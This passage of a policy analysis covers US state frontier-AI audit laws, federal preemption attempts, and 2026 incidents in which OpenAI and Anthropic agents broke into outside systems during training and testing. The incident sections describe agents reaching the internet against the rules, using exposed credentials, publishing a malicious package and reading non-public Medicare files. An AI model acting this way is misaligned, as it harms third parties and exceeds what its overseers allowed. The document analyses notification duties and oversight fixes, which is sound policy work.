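The second problem is harder to avoid. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, banned managers from interfering with them, and required the agency to check certain assumptions about pilots' behaviour before delegating critical features. An expert panel found in February 2024 that Boeing's changes had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. The problem therefore persisted for years despite new laws and a regulator that employs thousands of specialists and can ground an aircraft.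 The Illinois agency that will receive the audit reports mainly handles emergencies such as floods, and the law gives it no power to stop the release of an AI model.

### What the companies supported, and what changed

The largest developers now support audits that their industry helped defeat in 2024. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that year, after much of the technology industry opposed the bill, which would have required third-party audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required an annual audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic backed SB 53 and OpenAI did not endorse it.

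The AI industry was divided over New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it when Hochul signed the softened version, while also calling for a federal law. A political fund whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

Both companies supported the Illinois bill in 2026, even though it contained the audit. Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency and Secure AI. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of confidential information. Legislators also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens couldn't sue under the law. The clarifications probably made the audit more workable. The delay and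 the ban on private lawsuits made the law easier on developers, though it's unclear from the report who asked for either.

Anthropic endorsed the two California bills on auditors in August, and OpenAI endorsed them hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's endorsement can't have changed the final text of SB 813, which the legislature had passed more than a week earlier. Trade associations had been more hostile. TechNet, for example, opposed SB 813 in the summer, partly because Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes with different rules.

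Many Americans suspect that the rules AI companies propose mainly serve the companies, and they have some reason to, since several of these bills became milder before developers backed them. The Illinois law requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which is hard to square with the simplest theory of capture, that large firms want costly rules to shut out small ones. Anthropic's June proposals also went further than any of the five laws. They included independent evaluators who could publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report, and pooled or public funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend on a single client.

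The developers' motives may also have been self-interested. By 2026 they faced the prospect of stricter federal rules or sudden orders like the one against Fable 5, and a yearly audit by a firm they choose is milder than either.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

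President Trump then acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked officials to draft legislation that would override them. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 came into force three weeks later as planned.

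Differences between state laws are less of a problem for frontier models than opponents suggest when they argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as so similar that together they amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three. A company that meets the shortest deadline and hires the auditor Illinois requires will have met most of the other two states' requirements. California and Illinois evidently see some merit in uniform rules themselves, since both limit local regulation. The California Legislature overrode local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state.

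The stronger argument for a federal law is that states can't do some of the work. Illinois has no classified laboratories or intelligence service, and it would be odd for one state's attorney general to decide how the whole country handles a model that threatens national security. This is a reason to add federal rules, but not to remove state rules before the federal ones exist.

Congress had not overridden these state laws by the start of December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January. Bills that would replace some state rules, such as Anthropic's October draft, now have to wait for the new Congress. Supporters of overriding the state laws will need votes from both parties to end debate in the Senate, so they will probably have to offer substantial federal requirements in return.

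Illinois's law already lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary.

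## Who was told when AI agents broke into outside systems

State laws on frontier AI direct incident reports to officials, but when an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, the owner usually needs to know first. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during training or testing, which neither company had intended.

The table gives the main dates, taken mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents presented to Australia's parliament.

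| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | Anthropic's models at three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From 11 July | 19 June | From April |
| Developer found it | 19 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July, but could not reach one of the three |
| A government heard | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, as the victim | Anthropic's account mentions no notice |
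| The public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September, from the government | 30 July |
| Break-in to discovery | 8 days | Up to 54 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Discovery to notice | 1 day | At least 29 days | 3 days |
| Break-in to notice | 9 days | 83 days | 88 to 117 days for the earliest |

In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the break-in, which is when a legal deadline would normally start. If the European code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 17 August, still 59 days after the break-in.

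Looking for incidents sooner would have saved more time. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting to search its test records. They involved only six of 141,006 test runs, so nobody was likely to find them by chance. Anthropic started the search because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review, prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. A confidential report to a regulator might not have prompted a rival to check its own records.

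### The victim that already knew

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. By his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether OpenAI was among those affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in an investigation of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and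 OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

In its written account, OpenAI says simply that its investigation connected the two events and that it notified Hugging Face. This is compatible with Willison's version, but in his, Hugging Face supplied the crucial fact. The nine-day delay probably did less damage than it would have done to an organisation that had noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, and neither had the Australian government.

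OpenAI could have acted earlier if its staff had shared what they knew. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found that agents had reached the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A law requiring companies to report to the state would have done little here, because the warning had not reached the people at OpenAI who could have acted on it.

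It is also not always obvious whom to notify. By 28 July OpenAI had found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the services' owners, who are not necessarily the account holders. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic told the registry that had hosted the package and identified a security company as the affected organisation, but didn't say in its account whether it had contacted whoever owned the other 14.

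### An email to a shared inbox

The Australian case had the longest known delay between discovery and notification. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI and the government say they found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice about the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had yet told the agency that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website five weeks earlier, and OpenAI may not have known either. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the Australian breach. On 26 August the company published its account of the Hugging Face incident and promised to handle warnings better. It did not write to Australia until 15 days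 later.

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a generic inbox that staff check once a day. Staff found the email about 35 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the Signals Directorate that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email.

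The email explained the flaw and offered evidence and a briefing, so OpenAI was not hiding the breach by then. But OpenAI sent it through a channel meant for outsiders who discover a weakness, even though its own agent had exploited this one. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, so it could presumably have found someone senior to call. The government was also slow, but it took nine days while OpenAI took 29.

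Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the OpenAI agent's Medicare breach on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it first. Investigators also examined whether the agent had affected three other federal and state bodies. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* later reported that the agent had reached other government data repositories.

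### Reports that no law clearly required

None of the AI laws in force that summer clearly required a developer to notify the organisations its agents had broken into. The reporting rules that did exist had other recipients:

- **Hugging Face.** California's law requires reports to a state office but may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. The European rules send reports to the AI Office but may not cover accidents during testing.
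- **Anthropic's three victims.** The same two sets of rules were in force, with the same doubts. Anthropic had also promised the Commerce Department in June that it would report malicious activity, as a condition of restoring Mythos 5, one of the models involved. But that promise was more naturally about criminals using the model than about the model's own behaviour during a test.
- **The Medicare portal.** Services Australia has 30 days by law to assess a suspected breach of its data, and an internal audit in 2023 found that it was missing this deadline, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That duty falls on the agency that holds the data. The government now wants to create a duty for AI companies as well.

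Notice to victims therefore depended largely on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI acted within days in two of the cases, which suggests that a short deadline is practical once a developer knows whose systems its agents have entered.

### Who answers for a shared test

Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that it ran with Irregular, an outside testing company. Irregular supplied the test environment and, in one case, gave a fictional company a name that matched a real website. Anthropic supplied the models without its normal monitoring and told the models they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed until July.

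Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This makes it more likely that someone will repair the faults, but it doesn't settle who would pay if a victim sued. A court might well divide the blame, because Anthropic could have prevented the harm by watching the tests as they ran, and Irregular could have prevented it by checking the connections.

Deciding who should report an incident is harder when a government runs the test, as in UK AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July 2026, when the institute's own testers ran the agents that acted on outsiders. The model's developer may not see what the agents are doing, and so may not know there is an incident to report. Yet the European code and the American state laws place their reporting duties on developers, and UK AISI works only by voluntary agreement. A government tester is also the kind of body that would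 normally receive incident reports. British ministers answer to Parliament for the institute's work, but Parliament can't ask about an incident unless it has heard of it.

Whoever runs the agents should probably have to notify the victims, because they can see the records first and stop the test. A testing agreement could name in advance who watches the agents, who can halt a run, and who must notify victims and within how many hours. Compensation is harder to settle. A developer that hides a model's known tendency to attack outside systems should bear much of the cost, but a government that asks for a model without safeguards can hardly expect the developer to pay for everything the model does while the government is using it.

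### Changes at the companies

OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments more strictly, training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and changing how it relays warnings internally. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also began requiring automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

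OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors it used in its investigation already knowing what behaviour to look for. The August account also sets no deadline for notifying an outside victim. Such a deadline might have helped Australia more than any change to internal alerts.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw suspicious records. It promised to monitor tests more continuously and check outside testing companies more strictly. A machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

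The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a review of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had asked them to assess how the models behaved, not whether the company told the right people in time. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of events, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

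Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include every transcript from its three incidents and some access to the models. Anthropic has withheld most of the transcripts from the public to protect the victims, so an outside reviewer who can read them all would be especially useful.

### Inquiries and a planned Australian law

Australia set up a task force and a rapid review by several government agencies. Its parliament held a hearing on 6 October. On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. These documents let outsiders check much of the timeline without relying on OpenAI's account.

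In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI laboratories across the industry, and there was also a Senate inquiry. Inquiries can establish who knew what, but they don't require developers to report future break-ins.

On 10 November the Australian government said it would legislate such a duty. Frontier AI companies would have to notify it rapidly of incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Mayger (2026) in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but has not published it in full. Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement gives no start date and no threshold for which companies it would cover.

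Defence minister Richard Marles said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". That claim is hard to reconcile with the government's failure to notice an intrusion for 12 weeks, even if the portal was old and held only statistics. The Home Affairs department has ordered a check of government systems by March 2027.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that neglects reasonable precautions and whose model then causes harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. But such laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and Hugging Face's chief executive believed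 OpenAI had no malicious intent. The new offence would avoid this difficulty because it would depend on what precautions the company took.

It could also discourage reporting, because a company that promptly described an incident might be giving prosecutors evidence to use against it. The review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. According to Piper Alderman, the government's announcement did not address whether officials could use the information in a report against the company that submitted it.
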